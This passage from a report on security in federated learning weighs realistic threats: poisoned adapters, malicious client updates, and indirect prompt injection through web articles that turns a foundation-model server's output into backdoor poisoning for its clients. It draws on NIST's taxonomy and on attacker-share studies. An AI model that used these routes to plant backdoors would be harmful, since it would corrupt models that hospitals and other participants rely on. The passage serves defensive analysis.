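Both studies show in the laboratory that a poisoned adapter is easy to make, but neither measures how many are in circulation. In a federation, the company might use a poisoned adapter in the model that generates its synthetic data, or a hospital might start its local training from one and unknowingly return the backdoor.

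### NIST's classification

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on predictive and generative systems separately. For predictive systems, it lists backdoor poisoning and model poisoning as types of poisoning attack. Malicious updates from federated clients are a standard example of model poisoning. For generative systems, it classifies poisoned training data and poisoned models as supply-chain attacks, and instructions hidden in material the model processes as indirect prompt injection.

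An attack through a foundation-model server can belong to several of these classes. Instructions hidden in a web article would be indirect prompt injection when the server's model processes them, and would lead to backdoor poisoning when the clients train on the model's output. If a company assigns the first risk to its language-model team and the second to its federated-learning team, it could easily leave neither team responsible for checking the output that passes from server to clients.

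### How many clients an attacker could control

Many experiments on malicious clients let the attacker control 10% to 45% of clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic for systems like Gboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. They consider up to 0.1% practical for an attacker who only tampers with data on the phones, and up to 0.01% for one who breaks into the phones and alters the updates.

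Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 for a cheap device, these would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep up with changes in Google's software. They point out that someone who controlled so many phones could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

At these shares, attacks meant to lower general accuracy did little damage once the server limited the length of updates. Accuracy fell by at most one point on three datasets. Plain averaging also did better than theory suggests, because most rounds included no attacker. (For handwritten characters, the paper gives two figures for the damage from 0.01% of clients sending malicious updates, about 2 points in one place and 10 in another.)

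The result for plain averaging depends on how many clients are selected in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues selected 25 to 50. With 50, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients appears in about 0.5% of rounds. They note that real systems may select up to 5,000, and the attacker would then appear in 39% of rounds. Large systems therefore depend more on a limit on updates, which Gboard has, than on the attacker rarely being selected.

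Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on general accuracy, and they acknowledge that simple data poisoning can plant a backdoor even where it fails to lower accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, 0.01% of participants were enough for a 50% success rate. Attackers who could only tamper with data needed 0.5%, five times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. The 0.01% result shows that a realistic share of clients can be enough to plant a backdoor, but not that Gboard is vulnerable, because the test averaged updates without limiting their size.

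The percentages make little sense for a federation of ten hospitals, where the smallest possible attacker is one hospital, or 10%, and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that malicious updates are not a practical threat in federations of banks or hospitals. These institutions sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside the system for a long time to keep altering updates. They also tested data poisoning with 50 institutions and found no effect, even with plain averaging.

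Contracts deter a hospital's managers from attacking their partners, but they do less to stop a dishonest employee or an outside intruder, and nothing to prevent an honest mistake. An attacker may not need access for long, since one training round can be enough to plant a backdoor. If each of ten hospitals independently had a 1% chance per year of a break-in that allowed such an attack, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 9.6%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why good security at each hospital may not be enough to protect the federation. One compromised update to shared training software could also affect all ten at once.

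The test with 50 institutions is also weak evidence about federations of ten, because its poisoned data came from a small percentage of the institutions' users and many honest institutions diluted it. In a small federation, a hospital that trains on a tampered public collection has far more influence. Experiments with one malicious client in ten are therefore reasonable for hospitals and banks, but four in ten would require several institutions to fail together or collude.

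Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker who controls a double-digit percentage of phones would most plausibly be an insider at the app's developer, who could probably control the server too. They set that case aside because the usual threat model assumes an honest server. The case matters more for foundation-model servers than for the systems they studied, because an insider doesn't need to control any phones when the server also generates training data.

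### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the attack studies discussed here documents a backdoor or a deliberate Byzantine attack on a federation in real use. The researchers attacked simulations or their own installations. The lack of documented cases is some evidence against frequent, clumsy attacks that wreck a model, because users and operators would notice those.

The absence of public reports is weak evidence that backdoor attacks haven't happened, because operators can easily miss a backdoor and a company that finds one may not disclose it. If only one backdoor in 20 ever became public, and attackers had planted a backdoor in each of three federations, there would still be an 86% chance that none had been reported. Few deployed systems have a foundation model on the server, so attackers have also had few opportunities to use attacks specific to such systems.

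Accidental faults are better documented, as at Site 48 in the glioblastoma federation.
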